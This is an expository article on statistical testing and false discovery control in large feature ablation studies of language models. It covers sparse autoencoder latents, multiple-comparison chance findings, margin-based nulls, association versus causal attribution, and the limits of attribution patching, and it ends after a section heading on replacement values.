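# Statistical Inference and False Discovery Control in Large Feature Ablation Studies

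## Ablating thousands of features and the chance findings that follow

Feature ablation is a method for finding out which internal parts of a neural network affect its behaviour. A researcher runs the network on some inputs, switches one part off, runs it again, and compares the outputs. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a network's behaviour by its internal computations, and a single study may now apply it to thousands of parts in turn. Any one comparison can show a large difference by chance, and sixteen thousand comparisons can include hundreds of these chance results. Researchers use statistical inference to distinguish them from real effects, and false discovery control to limit their share of the reported findings.

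### Activations, features and latents

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. On the way it produces activations: the numbers a network computes internally at one layer and token position for a given input. Modern language models are mostly transformers, and in a transformer each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the residual stream after layer $\ell$ as a plain sum:

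$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ represents the input token, and $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is the output of layer $k$'s attention heads, which carry information between token positions. $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ is the output of a block that transforms each position separately. Because these terms are summed, a researcher can subtract one contribution at a given layer without changing the others. The later layers then compute from the altered vector.

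What should count as one part? A single neuron is the obvious candidate, but many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, so researchers have looked for better units. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a trained dictionary that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions out of thousands. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, give the decomposition, which in slightly different letters is

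$$h = \sum_j a_j d_j + b + \varepsilon$$

Each dictionary entry $j$ is a latent with a fixed direction $d_j$ and a strength $a_j$ that depends on the input and is usually zero. The vector $b$ is the same for every input, and $\varepsilon$ is what the dictionary fails to reproduce. The training objective combines the reconstruction error with a penalty on active latents, so only a few are active on any token.

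Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, use "latent" to distinguish these learned directions from the concepts the model is supposed to represent. "Feature" is a looser term. Barez and colleagues include causal relevance in their definition of a feature, but a study that tests for causal relevance cannot assume it. In such a study, a feature is any single unit being tested, whether a neuron, an attention head, a direction in activation space or a latent.

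Gemma Scope is a public collection of more than 400 such dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million latents in total. One of them covers the residual stream at layer 12 of the smallest model and has 16,384 latents. Its reconstructions are good but imperfect. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* page lists a prediction loss of 2.94 for the untouched model, 3.05 when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the real activation, and 12.44 when the activation is ablated entirely.

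### One ablation, step by step

Take the prompt "The capital of France is" and one latent $j$. (The numbers are invented.)

1. Run the prompt unchanged and record an output measure. Let it be the log-probability of the correct answer, the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to "Paris". Say it is −0.60, a probability of 55 per cent.
2. Run the prompt again. At the chosen layer, read off the latent's strength $a_j$ at each token position and change the residual stream from $h$ to $h + (r - a_j)d_j$, where $r$ is the replacement value. With $r = 0$ the edit subtracts the latent's whole contribution. Everything downstream then runs as usual.
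3. Subtract the first output from the second. If the log-probability is now −0.85, the ablation effect on this prompt is −0.25, and the probability of "Paris" has dropped to 43 per cent.
4. Do the same on many prompts and average the differences.

Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) applied the edit in step 2 to latents of two Gemma 3 models in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), which ablates latents in models of gene activity, uses a longer procedure that decodes the dictionary's output with and without the latent and uses only the difference. Both methods leave the reconstruction error $\varepsilon$ in place, so the dictionary's flaws do not appear as an effect of the latent.

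Papers differ in their sign conventions and output measures. Marks and colleagues subtract "before" from "after", as in step 3, so a harmful ablation has a negative effect. Barez and colleagues do the reverse. Nourbakhsh and colleagues, who work with multiple-choice questions, measure the margin between the correct answer and the strongest wrong one.

### From one ablation to 16,384 tests

In the running example, a researcher repeats the procedure for each of the 16,384 latents in one layer, using 500 prompts and the log-probability of the correct answer as the output measure. That makes 500 clean runs and up to 8,192,000 ablated ones. Many of the ablated runs can be skipped, because setting a silent latent to zero changes nothing. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives an idea of how many. Of the 425,984 latents across the 26 layers of one small model, only about 10,700 to 31,100 per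 example differed between an input and its altered version, and only those could receive a nonzero score. A latent that stays silent on all 500 prompts has not really been tested. For simplicity, the example assumes that every latent fires often enough to get a proper test.

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) gives one reason to test every feature instead of a promising few. Selective tracing had shown only the "tip of the iceberg", and exhaustive tracing found highly connected latents that nobody had annotated.

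The result is a list of 16,384 average effects, and hardly any of them will be exactly zero. The network is deterministic, but the prompts are only a sample, and another 500 of the same kind would give somewhat different averages. So for each latent, the researcher tries to reject a default claim, called the null hypothesis, that the latent's average effect over all prompts of this kind is exactly zero. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true.

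Suppose a latent has an average effect of −0.012 across 500 prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between prompts. The standard error of the average is $0.10/\sqrt{500} \approx 0.0045$, so the observed effect is about 2.7 standard errors from zero. If the true average effect were zero, a result at least this far from zero in either direction would occur about 7 times in 1,000, which is a p-value of 0.007.

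A researcher who rejects the null hypothesis whenever p is below 0.05 can still declare a latent relevant when its null is true (a false positive) or miss a latent that has a real effect (a false negative). The threshold limits the chance of a false positive in each test, but not across all the tests together, and it does not limit false negatives.

### What chance alone produces

Assume that no latent in the layer matters, so that all 16,384 null hypotheses are true. A valid p-value then falls below 0.05 in 5 per cent of tests, and

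$$16{,}384 \times 0.05 \approx 819, \qquad 16{,}384 \times 0.001 \approx 16.$$

If ablating the latents had no real effect, an average of 819 would still pass the usual threshold of p < 0.05, and 16 would pass p < 0.001. About 115 would have p-values at least as low as that of the latent with p = 0.007.

These are averages, and they hold whether or not the tests are independent. If the tests were independent, the count at 0.05 would nearly always fall between about 760 and 880. But all the tests use the same 500 prompts, and latents that fire together tend to produce false positives together, so real counts can vary much more. A researcher who finds 1,000 latents below 0.05 therefore can't subtract 819 and conclude that the other 181 are real effects.

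The chance of at least one false positive rises quickly with the number of tests. For $m$ independent tests at level $\alpha$, it is $1-(1-\alpha)^m$. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) calculates that at the 0.05 level it is more than 64 per cent for twenty tests and more than 99 per cent for a hundred. With 16,384 tests, a false positive is almost certain even at the 0.001 level, and 16,384 latents is now a small dictionary. The dictionaries for the newer Gemma 3 models come in widths from 16k to 1m, and Hugging Face's *gemma scope 2 4b it* page generally recommends 64k or 256k. At 256k, about 13,000 latents would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance alone.

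Some latents usually do matter. If 200 of them have real effects, each with an 80 per cent chance of being detected at the 0.05 threshold, the researcher finds about 160 of them, along with about 809 false positives from the other 16,184. More than four in five of the "significant" latents are then false. Tightening the threshold to 0.001 cuts the false positives to about 16, but the test then detects only about 62 of the 200 real effects.

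The example also shows why a p-value below 0.05 does not mean there is a 5 per cent chance that the null is true. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found this very common misreading and related errors even among people with advanced statistical training.

Chance findings also appear in small families of tests. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) checks whether a popular way of scoring the importance of latents agrees with the effects of interventions. Of the more than 30 tests in its uncorrected tables, exactly two have p below 0.05. The paper points out that about this many would be expected if there were no real effects, and it reports corrected counts in the main text. In brain imaging, an uncorrected analysis in 2009 found apparent brain activity in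 a dead salmon.

### An early case: 96 attention heads

Researchers were switching off units one at a time before sparse autoencoders were introduced. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) clamped units of image classifiers to a fixed value and measured the drop in accuracy. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) similarly removed attention heads, tested each removal for significance, and reported enough detail for readers to calculate how many significant results to expect by chance.

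Their main model translates English into French. Its encoder, the half that processes the English sentence, has six layers of sixteen self-attention heads, 96 in all. Michel and colleagues replaced the output of one head at a time with zeros and scored the translations by BLEU, a measure of overlap with human reference translations that runs from 0 to 100. The intact model scored 36.05. They tested each change with a paired bootstrap, in which they redrew the test sentences at random a thousand times, scored both versions of the model on every redraw, and checked how consistently one beat the other. They called a change significant at p < 0.01.

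Eight heads passed. Removing four of them lowered the score, and removing the other four raised it. The changes were small. No single removal lowered the score by more than 0.53 points or raised it by more than 0.24.

If no head mattered, we would expect 96 × 0.01 = 0.96 significant results, or 1.92 if the threshold applied to rises and falls separately. Even at the higher figure, if the tests were independent, eight or more significant results would occur by chance in fewer than one study in a thousand. The tests are not independent, because they share the same sentences, but Michel and colleagues also repeated the removals on a second, quite different test set, and the heads' effects on the two sets correlated at above 0.5. Chance effects specific to one set of sentences would not produce that correlation, so some of these heads very probably do matter. Still, we would expect about one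 of the eight results to be due to chance, and the table doesn't show which. The direction of the effect doesn't settle it, because a head may well interfere with good translation, so the results for the four heads whose removal helped could also be real.

Michel and colleagues put more emphasis on the 88 heads that did not pass, concluding that most heads are redundant "given the rest of the model". That qualification matters because when they removed heads cumulatively from the whole translation model, they could take out about 20 per cent before the score dropped sharply. The model can do without many heads when they are removed one at a time, but not when they are removed together. A non-significant ablation is therefore weak evidence that a head does nothing, since the test may have missed a small effect or other heads may have compensated for the missing one.

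### What a sound study has to settle

Interpretability has no agreed procedure for controlling these chance findings. Barez and colleagues criticize the use of carefully selected examples and the lack of baselines. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a review by twelve statisticians, lists multiple-testing methods for screens of thousands of neurons among the tools that statisticians have yet to develop. A researcher using any such method must still answer five questions.

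- Which claim is under test? Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, compared 24,576 latents of the small language model GPT-2 between failed and successful trials of a name-completion task, and 146 differed even after a strict correction. The strongest fired almost only on prompts containing "the keys", 93 per cent of which the model got wrong. Yet zeroing that latent on the 45 prompts in question moved accuracy from 6.7 to 4.4 per cent, a single prompt, and in the wrong direction. The correction had guarded against chance. It could not turn a correlation into a cause.
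- What replaces the ablated value? Morcos and colleagues found that clamping a unit to its mean did more damage than clamping it to zero, so the same unit can look more or less important depending on a choice that has nothing to do with the unit.
- What is the effect compared with? An effect that differs from zero may still be no larger than the effect of an arbitrary intervention. Nourbakhsh and colleagues ran the same edits on randomly chosen active latents, and could therefore report that their selected latents shifted the answer margin more than random ones did.
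- Which error rate does the study control? It may limit the probability of even one false positive, or it may tolerate some and limit their expected share among the findings, as the widely used Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does.
- Which data chose the features? *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) warns that if a researcher scans many components and picks the best-looking one, an uncorrected confidence interval for it is too optimistic. Nourbakhsh and colleagues avoided part of this by choosing their latents on one set of questions and intervening on another. But for each latent they then took up to ten test prompts on which it fired most strongly, so their effects describe a latent near its peak and not on an average prompt.

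## What it means to say that a feature is causally relevant

Calling a feature causally relevant can mean several things, and each meaning needs its own null hypothesis. Let $D_j(x)$ be the ablation effect of feature $j$ on prompt $x$, and let $\mu_j$ be its average over all prompts of the kind under study. The running example tested the weakest claim in this table, that $\mu_j$ is not zero.

| Claim about feature $j$ | Null hypothesis to reject |
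|---|---|
| Ablating it changes the output on average | $\mu_j = 0$ |
| The average change is large enough to matter | $\lvert\mu_j\rvert \le \delta$, for a margin $\delta$ fixed in advance |
| The change exceeds that of a comparable perturbation | $\lvert\mu_j\rvert \le \lvert\mu_c\rvert$, where $c$ is a control such as a random direction |
| The effect is specific to one task or concept | Ablation does no more harm on that task or concept than elsewhere |
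| The feature is necessary for the behaviour | With the feature ablated, performance stays at or above a chosen floor |
| The feature is sufficient for the behaviour | With the feature restored to a run that lacks the behaviour, performance stays at or below a chosen target |

The evidence supports only the first claim for the latent with an average effect of −0.012 and a p-value of 0.007. Its effect could still be trivial, no larger than that of a random direction, or equally harmful to every prediction the model makes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists this mismatch between the quantity measured and the quantity claimed as one of four ways interpretability findings fail. Its example is a study that shows a concept can be decoded from the activations and concludes that the network computes it.

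### Necessary and sufficient features

Suppose two features, A and B, are active on a prompt, and the network answers correctly as long as at least one of them is active. Ablating A doesn't change the answer, because B is still active, so A is not necessary. But restoring only A in a run where both are ablated brings back the correct answer, so A is sufficient. If the network instead requires both features, each is necessary and neither is sufficient. A researcher who ablates one feature at a time would find both features in the second network and neither in the first.

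*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the term overdetermination for cases in which several pathways are each enough to produce a behavior, and argues that such cases are common in neural networks. Later components may also partly compensate for a missing one (self-repair). Both make it hard to show that a feature is necessary.

The choice of experiment determines which of the two claims a study can address. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "noising" from "denoising". In noising, which bears on necessity, the researcher takes a run that shows the behaviour and overwrites one component with its value from a reference prompt. In denoising, which bears on sufficiency, the researcher takes the reference run and inserts the component's value from the run that shows the behaviour. Both are widely used, and a component can score high on one and near zero on the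 other.

Showing that a component is causally relevant does not show what it does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates causal relevance from causal role, using an example from songbirds. When experimenters briefly silence a certain brain region in a zebra finch, singing breaks down at once, but when they destroy the region permanently, singing suffers for a while and then recovers. The sudden silencing disturbed the circuits downstream, so its immediate effect was a poor guide to the region's function. To identify a role, a researcher has to state in advance which operation the component is thought to perform and then test predictions that follow from it, such as which later quantities should change and which should not.

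### Averages that hide effects

The first three rows of the table use $\mu_j$, an average that keeps the sign of each effect, so positive and negative effects can cancel. Consider a latent that promotes the name "Mary", on a set of prompts where the right answer is Mary half the time and John the other half. If ablating the latent lowers the log-probability of the right answer by 0.2 on the Mary prompts and raises it by 0.2 on the John prompts, then $\mu_j$ is zero, although the latent has an effect on every prompt.

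Kramár and colleagues measure this with a cancellation ratio:

$$1 - \frac{\left|\sum_x D_j(x)\right|}{\sum_x \left|D_j(x)\right|}$$

It is 0 when all effects have the same sign and 1 when they cancel completely, as in the example. They found frequent cancellation in a name-completion task, and their estimates average the absolute values of the effects instead, $\mathbb{E}\,|D_j(x)|$.

Averaging the sizes keeps positive and negative effects from cancelling, but it makes the null hypothesis of a zero average too easy to reject. The network is deterministic, so the researcher measures each $D_j(x)$ with practically no noise, and any effect on even one prompt refutes the null. The average size is therefore not very informative until the researcher compares it with a margin or a control.

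An average over all prompts can also bury a feature that is rarely active. Setting a silent latent to zero has no effect, so

$$\mu_j = \pi_j \times \mathbb{E}\left[D_j(x) \mid \text{latent } j \text{ fires on } x\right],$$

where $\pi_j$ is the share of prompts on which it fires. Take a latent that fires on 4 prompts in 10,000 and lowers the log-probability of the right answer by 2.5 each time, which divides the probability by about 12. Its average effect over all prompts is −0.001, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A different latent could have the same average and the same standard deviation because it fires everywhere and does almost nothing. The two summary numbers can't tell them apart.

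A claim that a feature is causally relevant should state which prompts it is about. For a rare latent, the average effect on prompts where it fires is usually more useful than the average over all prompts, provided the researcher also reports the firing rate.

### Why the average effect is almost never exactly zero

Ablating an active latent changes the residual stream, which shifts most of the later computation at least slightly. The average effect is exactly zero if the latent never fires or its direction has no influence on later layers. Otherwise, the shifts would have to cancel exactly over all prompts of the kind being studied, which hardly ever happens. The point null, $\mu_j = 0$, is therefore false for nearly every active latent, and whether a test rejects it depends mainly on how many prompts the researcher runs.

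The test statistic for an observed average $\hat\mu$ with standard deviation $s$ over $n$ prompts is

$$t = \frac{\hat\mu}{s/\sqrt{n}} = \sqrt{n}\,\frac{\hat\mu}{s}.$$

If the average is 0.001 and the standard deviation is 0.05, the ratio $\hat\mu/s$ is 0.02. At 10,000 prompts $t$ is 2, just past the usual threshold. At 100,000 prompts it is 6.3, and the p-value is about 3 in 10 billion, small enough to remain significant after any standard correction for 16,384 tests. The effect is the same size in both cases, lowering a probability of 55 per cent to 54.95 per cent. The same thing happened in brain imaging when researchers averaged an unusually large number of scans and found that nearly the whole brain responded to a simple task.

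Controlling the false discovery rate does not prevent latents with tiny effects from being counted as relevant. A false discovery is a rejected null hypothesis that was true, and the null of no effect is false for any latent with an effect, however small. If all 16,384 latents have some tiny effect, a study with enough prompts can reject the null for every one of them with a false discovery rate of zero.

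### Testing against a margin

To fix this, the researcher tests the second claim in the table. They choose a margin $\delta$, below which an effect counts as negligible, and try to reject the minimum-effect null $|\mu_j| \le \delta$.

The test follows from the ordinary one. With many prompts, $\hat\mu$ is approximately normal around the true $\mu_j$, with standard error $SE = s/\sqrt{n}$. The researcher will reject when $|\hat\mu|$ is large enough. The null now allows every true value from $-\delta$ to $\delta$, and the chance of a large $|\hat\mu|$ is greatest when the true value sits at one of the two ends. A test that keeps its error rate there keeps it everywhere inside. So the p-value is the probability of a result at least as large as $|\hat\mu|$ when the true effect equals $\delta$:

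$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta - |\hat\mu|}{SE}\right) + \Phi\!\left(\frac{-\delta - |\hat\mu|}{SE}\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. When $\delta = 0$, the formula reduces to the usual two-sided p-value. When $\delta$ is more than about one standard error, the second term is negligible, and $p < 0.05$ means $|\hat\mu| > \delta + 1.645\,SE$.

Here are four cases with a margin of 0.01, which corresponds to a change from 55 to about 54.5 per cent.

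| Average effect (size) | Standard deviation | Prompts | p, point null | p, margin of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 10,000 | 0.046 | > 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 100,000 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | > 0.99 |
| 0.012 | 0.10 | 500 | 0.007 | 0.33 |
| 0.012 | 0.10 | 10,000 | < 10⁻³⁰ | 0.02 |

More data no longer turns a trivial effect into a finding. But the latent from the running example also fails at 500 prompts, because an estimate of 0.012 with a standard error of 0.0045 is quite compatible with a true effect of 0.01. It passes only with 10,000 prompts.

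A feature that fails this test may still have a non-negligible effect. To show that the effect is negligible, a researcher has to reject the null hypothesis $|\mu_j| \ge \theta$ for some threshold $\theta$. Kramár and colleagues use such a test to check what a fast screen may have missed. They set aside the components that the screen ranked highest, overwrite random subsets of the rest, and compare the runs in which a given component was overwritten with the runs in which it was not. Then they take the largest p-value over all the remaining components, so a small result lets them conclude that every one of these components has an effect below $\theta$.

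### How to justify a margin

The formula works for any $\delta$, so the choice of a particular value needs a separate justification. The most direct one is based on how large a change in the behaviour matters. If nobody would care about a change of less than one BLEU point in a translation model, then the margin is one BLEU point. None of the eight attention heads that Michel and colleagues found significant would have met that margin, since no removal changed the score by more than 0.53.

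A researcher can also derive the margin from the measurement error. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an example from physics, in which a program infers an unseen particle whenever the electric charge going into a process fails to match the charge coming out. With a significance test alone, the program inferred a particle when the instruments were miscalibrated by a few per cent and nothing was missing. With a margin of 6 per cent of the input charge, three times the measurement noise, it ignored those cases and still recovered a real hidden charge of 1.200 as 1.192. However, with this margin the program also fails to report a real particle carrying 5 per cent of the charge, even though the resulting imbalance is 31σ.

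Some margins are only conventions. In one of their analyses in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) treat effects of up to 0.001 standard deviations of the answer's log-probability as negligible. Even this tiny margin removed 208 of the 756 latent-task combinations under study, all of which a statistical procedure had selected.

A researcher who cannot defend any single margin can report a lower bound on each effect, $|\hat\mu| - 1.645\,SE$, and let readers choose their own. For the latent in the running example, the bound is about 0.005, so a reader who thinks 0.005 matters can count it as a finding, but one who requires 0.01 can't. The margin also has to be applied to the right prompts. The rare latent that divides the probability by 12 falls below any sensible margin when its effect is averaged over all prompts, but easily passes on the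 prompts where it fires.

### Association is a different estimand

Many studies choose their latents without any intervention. They rank latents by how closely the activations vary with the behaviour across prompts, then ablate or amplify the highest-ranked ones. The rankings use correlations, rank tests or the coefficients of a linear probe (a regression of the output on the activation). Guo and colleagues ask whether any such ranking can determine what an intervention will do.

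The quantity they want to know is the intervention attribution, the first-order effect of a specified edit, averaged over prompts:

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\right]$$

$H$ is the activation, and $F(H)$ is the output, here the log-probability of the correct answer. The edit $\Delta(H)$ is what the intervention adds to the activation. For example, setting latent $j$ to zero adds $-a_j d_j$ at each token position. The gradient $\nabla F(H)$ gives the rate at which the output changes as the activation moves in each direction, so its product with a small edit predicts the change in the output.

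A two-dimensional example illustrates their argument that association does not determine this quantity. Suppose two prompts have activations (0, 0) and (1, 0) and outputs 0 and 1, respectively, and the intervention moves the activation along the second coordinate.

1. A correlation or a probe uses only the activations and outputs that the prompts produce. On both prompts, the second coordinate is 0.
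2. The function $F(x) = x_1$ fits these data perfectly. So does $F(x) = x_1 + t\,x_2$, for every number $t$.
3. All these functions agree on both prompts, so every correlation, rank test and probe coefficient comes out the same for all of them.
4. Moving one unit along the second coordinate changes the output by $t$, which could be any number, positive or negative.

The activations from $n$ prompts differ along at most $n - 1$ directions, while the residual streams in Guo and colleagues' experiments have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions at each position. If the average edit points even partly outside the space spanned by those differences, the observed data are compatible with every possible attribution. In the groups of prompts they examined, more than 99.9 per cent of the length of a typical steering edit (one that adds a fixed amount of a latent's direction) lay outside this space, partly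 because each group had at most eleven prompts. The argument shows that activations and outputs alone cannot settle the attribution, but the network is a known function, so one backward pass per prompt gives the gradient and settles it.

A probe can give a wrong estimate of a causal effect even along directions that the prompts cover. If two coordinates are equal on every prompt and the output depends only on the second, a probe on the first gives a slope of 1, although changing the first alone has no effect on the output.

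Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, with one sparse autoencoder each, on eleven tasks such as recalling capitals and adding numbers. They selected candidate latents with an association method, using a Benjamini-Hochberg correction at 5 per cent. For these latents, the attribution was typically only 3 to 5 per cent of the probe coefficient. They then ablated single latents on held-out prompts and checked the direction of the change. Among cases with a nonzero effect, the gradient predicted the direction correctly in 91 to 97 per cent, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for the probe.

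The second range is well below the 50 per cent of a coin toss because the probe uses only the last token of the prompt. Many latents never fire there, and for these it predicts a change of exactly zero, which counts as a miss. Among the combinations of latent and task where both the attribution and the probe's prediction exceeded the 0.001 threshold, their signs agreed in 217 of 331. So when the probe does predict a change, it is better than a coin toss but still wrong about a third of the time. Averaging over all positions removed most of the zero predictions, but the sign still disagreed with the attribution in 16 to 54 per cent of cases.

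One of their prompts shows how this affects a ranking. Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the latent that the association method ranked first out of 39 changed this to 0.353, while ablating the one it ranked 23rd changed it to 0.403 with an edit a quarter of the size. They chose the example after seeing their main results, but the broader comparison supports the same conclusion. In all 28 combinations of model and task, sets of latents chosen by attribution had larger ablation effects on held-out prompts than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients. Attribution has an advantage in this comparison because it estimates ablation effects directly. Its lead over the association method that supplied the candidates was smaller, and the confidence interval included zero.

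As with Moghadasi and Ghaderi's latents, no correction for multiple tests closes this gap. Knockoffs, which compare each feature with a synthetic copy, do not close it either.

### Attribution patching and the limits of the gradient

The same gradient has been in use for some years as a shortcut. Attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing a component's activation with its value from another prompt. In the notation of Kramár and colleagues, for a component $n$,

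$$\hat I(n) = \left(n(x^{\text{noise}}) - n(x^{\text{clean}})\right)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the output measure and the derivative comes from the clean run. This is the attribution on one pair of prompts, with the difference between the two activations as the edit. Two forward passes and one backward pass yield the estimate for every component at once. In the running example, where the replacement value is zero, 500 clean runs and 500 backward passes would stand in for up to 8,192,000 ablated runs.

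The researcher has to multiply the edit by the gradient on each prompt and then average the products. Multiplying a latent's average activation by the average gradient leaves out the covariance between the two. Guo and colleagues found that under zero-ablation this covariance was the larger part of the attribution for 17 to 52 per cent of the selected latents, depending on the model. Latents that rarely fire are especially prone to this.

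The estimate also assumes that the output changes linearly between the old activation and the new one. In a one-dimensional example from Guo and colleagues, the output is $F(x) = x^2/4$ and the activation is 2. The gradient there is 1, so the estimated change from setting the activation to zero is −2. The true change is −1, because the gradient shrinks as the activation approaches zero.

Kramár and colleagues describe two situations in which the estimate misses important components.

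- Saturation. If an attention head already puts 99.9 per cent of its attention on one token, a small change in its input hardly moves it, and the gradient is close to zero. Replacing the input completely may still redirect the head. They fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the steps after that.
- Cancellation between paths. Suppose a component adds 1.00 to the output directly and takes away 0.90 through later layers, for a total of 0.10. If the estimate for the second path is off by a tenth, at −0.99, the total comes out as 0.01, ten times too small. Their fix blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the sizes of the resulting estimates.

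Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the remaining error to curvature. For an edit $\delta$ to an activation $a$, the true effect minus the estimate is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top \nabla^2 F(a)\,\delta + \text{a smaller remainder}.$$

In the example with $x^2/4$, this term is +1, which is the correction needed. They show that the curvature comes from the whole network downstream and has almost no correlation with the curvature of the component's own activation function, which earlier fixes had relied on. Dividing the size of the term by the size of the estimate gives a reliability score. A score of 1 means the omitted term is as large as the estimate.

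Across fourteen combinations of model and task, the average error on the five components with the largest true effects ranged from 7 to 69 per cent of the full range of true effects. One attention head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest true effect but ranked 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Its reliability score was 1.32, far above the recommended threshold of 0.3 for a closer look, and adding the curvature term moved it up to 12th. However, the score gives many false alarms. In one test at the 0.3 threshold, it caught 89 per cent of the badly wrong estimates, but only 36 per cent of the estimates it flagged were badly wrong.

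Single latents are an easier case than whole attention heads because the edits are usually smaller. The gradient predicted the sign of single-latent ablation effects well in all four models that Guo and colleagues tested, but it predicted their size less consistently. Predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.94 in GPT-2 and 0.97 in Llama, but only at about 0.6 in the two Gemma models. When they steered by five times a latent's maximum activation, the attribution was off by more than half for 65 to 74 per cent of the selected latents. Attribution patching is therefore a good way to choose which latents to ablate, but a claim about ablation effects still needs the ablations. Later statistical correction cannot recover latents that the screen misses, because they are never tested.

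### Enriched features under ablation

Most feature labels imply the fourth claim in the table, specificity. A researcher sees that a latent fires mostly before the word "money" and calls it the money latent, which implies that it helps the model predict "money" in particular. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reports how often ablation supports such a label.

The experiment used sparse autoencoders at two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, two small language models. It split 1,200 Wikipedia passages into three parts, for training the autoencoders, labelling the latents and testing the labels. A latent's label was the next token with the highest enrichment, meaning its frequency after the latent fired relative to its normal frequency. Latents with an enrichment above 4 counted as labelled, and the test covered the 150 most enriched from each of the four layers, 600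 in all.

For each latent $f$ with concept $C$, the test subtracted the latent's contribution from the residual stream and measured how much the prediction loss rose where the next token was $C$ ($\Delta L_C$) and everywhere else ($\Delta L_{\neg C}$). The specificity score is the difference in units of its standard error:

$$S_f = \frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}}{SE\left[\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}\right]}$$

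A latent had support if $S_f$ exceeded 1.96 and $\Delta L_C$ was positive. For each latent, the experiment also scored three matched controls on the same concept. These controls came from the same layer and had similar firing rates and activation strengths, but different labels.

Of the 600 latents, 191 were excluded because their concept was too rare in the third part of the text, and four more because they had no suitable control. More than half of the 191 had the same label, the second half of the name "Townsend", which came from one article. Among the remaining 405, ablation supported 45 per cent of the labels and 0.5 per cent of the matched controls. The difference was 45 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 29 to 58.

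| Configuration | Latents tested | Labels supported | Controls supported | Positive controls detected | Positive controls with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 93 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 111 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 99 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 102 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.19 |

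The low rate for controls is about what chance would produce. A latent with no specific effect exceeds 1.96 about 2.5 per cent of the time, and with one control per latent instead of three, the rate was 2 per cent. So enrichment carries information about what a latent does. But fewer than half of the most strongly enriched latents passed, even though they were the best candidates out of thousands.

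The other labels may lack a specific effect, or the test may have failed to detect it. A positive control, an intervention that should produce the effect if the test works, helps to separate these possibilities. The control here was to ablate the direction in the residual stream that most increases the score of the concept's token, which should hurt that token more than others. It did so in the two Pythia-160M configurations, where the test detected 90 per cent of these directions. The test supported 40 per cent of the labels there and none of the other controls. Low sensitivity alone could explain the shortfall in supported labels only if the latents' effects are much weaker than those of the positive-control directions, which were built to have strong effects. That is quite possible.

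The positive controls failed in both Pythia-410M configurations. Ablating the direction often damaged the concept less than the rest of the text, and at layer 8 this happened in 93 per cent of cases. The test still supported 42 per cent of the labels at that layer, so the problem is probably with the controls rather than the test. Either way, the test's sensitivity there is unknown.

There are two other reasons for caution about the figure of 0.45. The score $S_f$ tests a point null, so with more text, smaller effects would pass and the share would probably rise. The experimenters also fixed their plan on 1 September 2026 but changed several parts of the procedure after seeing a first result, including the definition of a concept, the form of the ablation and the standard error. The first run had given 0.46, against 0.07 for controls, so the main contrast does not depend on those changes.

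The experiment also included the reverse intervention, in which the latent was switched on where it is normally inactive, to test whether the model then predicted the concept better. This test supported 65% of the 405 labels, including 100 of the 222 that ablation had not supported. At least one of the two interventions supported 70% of the labels. Overdetermination would produce this pattern, because a latent can promote its concept without being needed for it when other latents have the same effect. But the switching-on test had no matched controls, so part of its higher rate of support may come from effects that any similar latent would have had.

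## What to put in place of the ablated activation

Ablating a feature means replacing its activation with another value, and the ablation effect depends on that value. The running example set each latent to zero. Setting the same latents to their average values would give a different list of 16,384 effects and would change the null hypothesis tested for each latent.

### Seven replacements and the hypotheses they test

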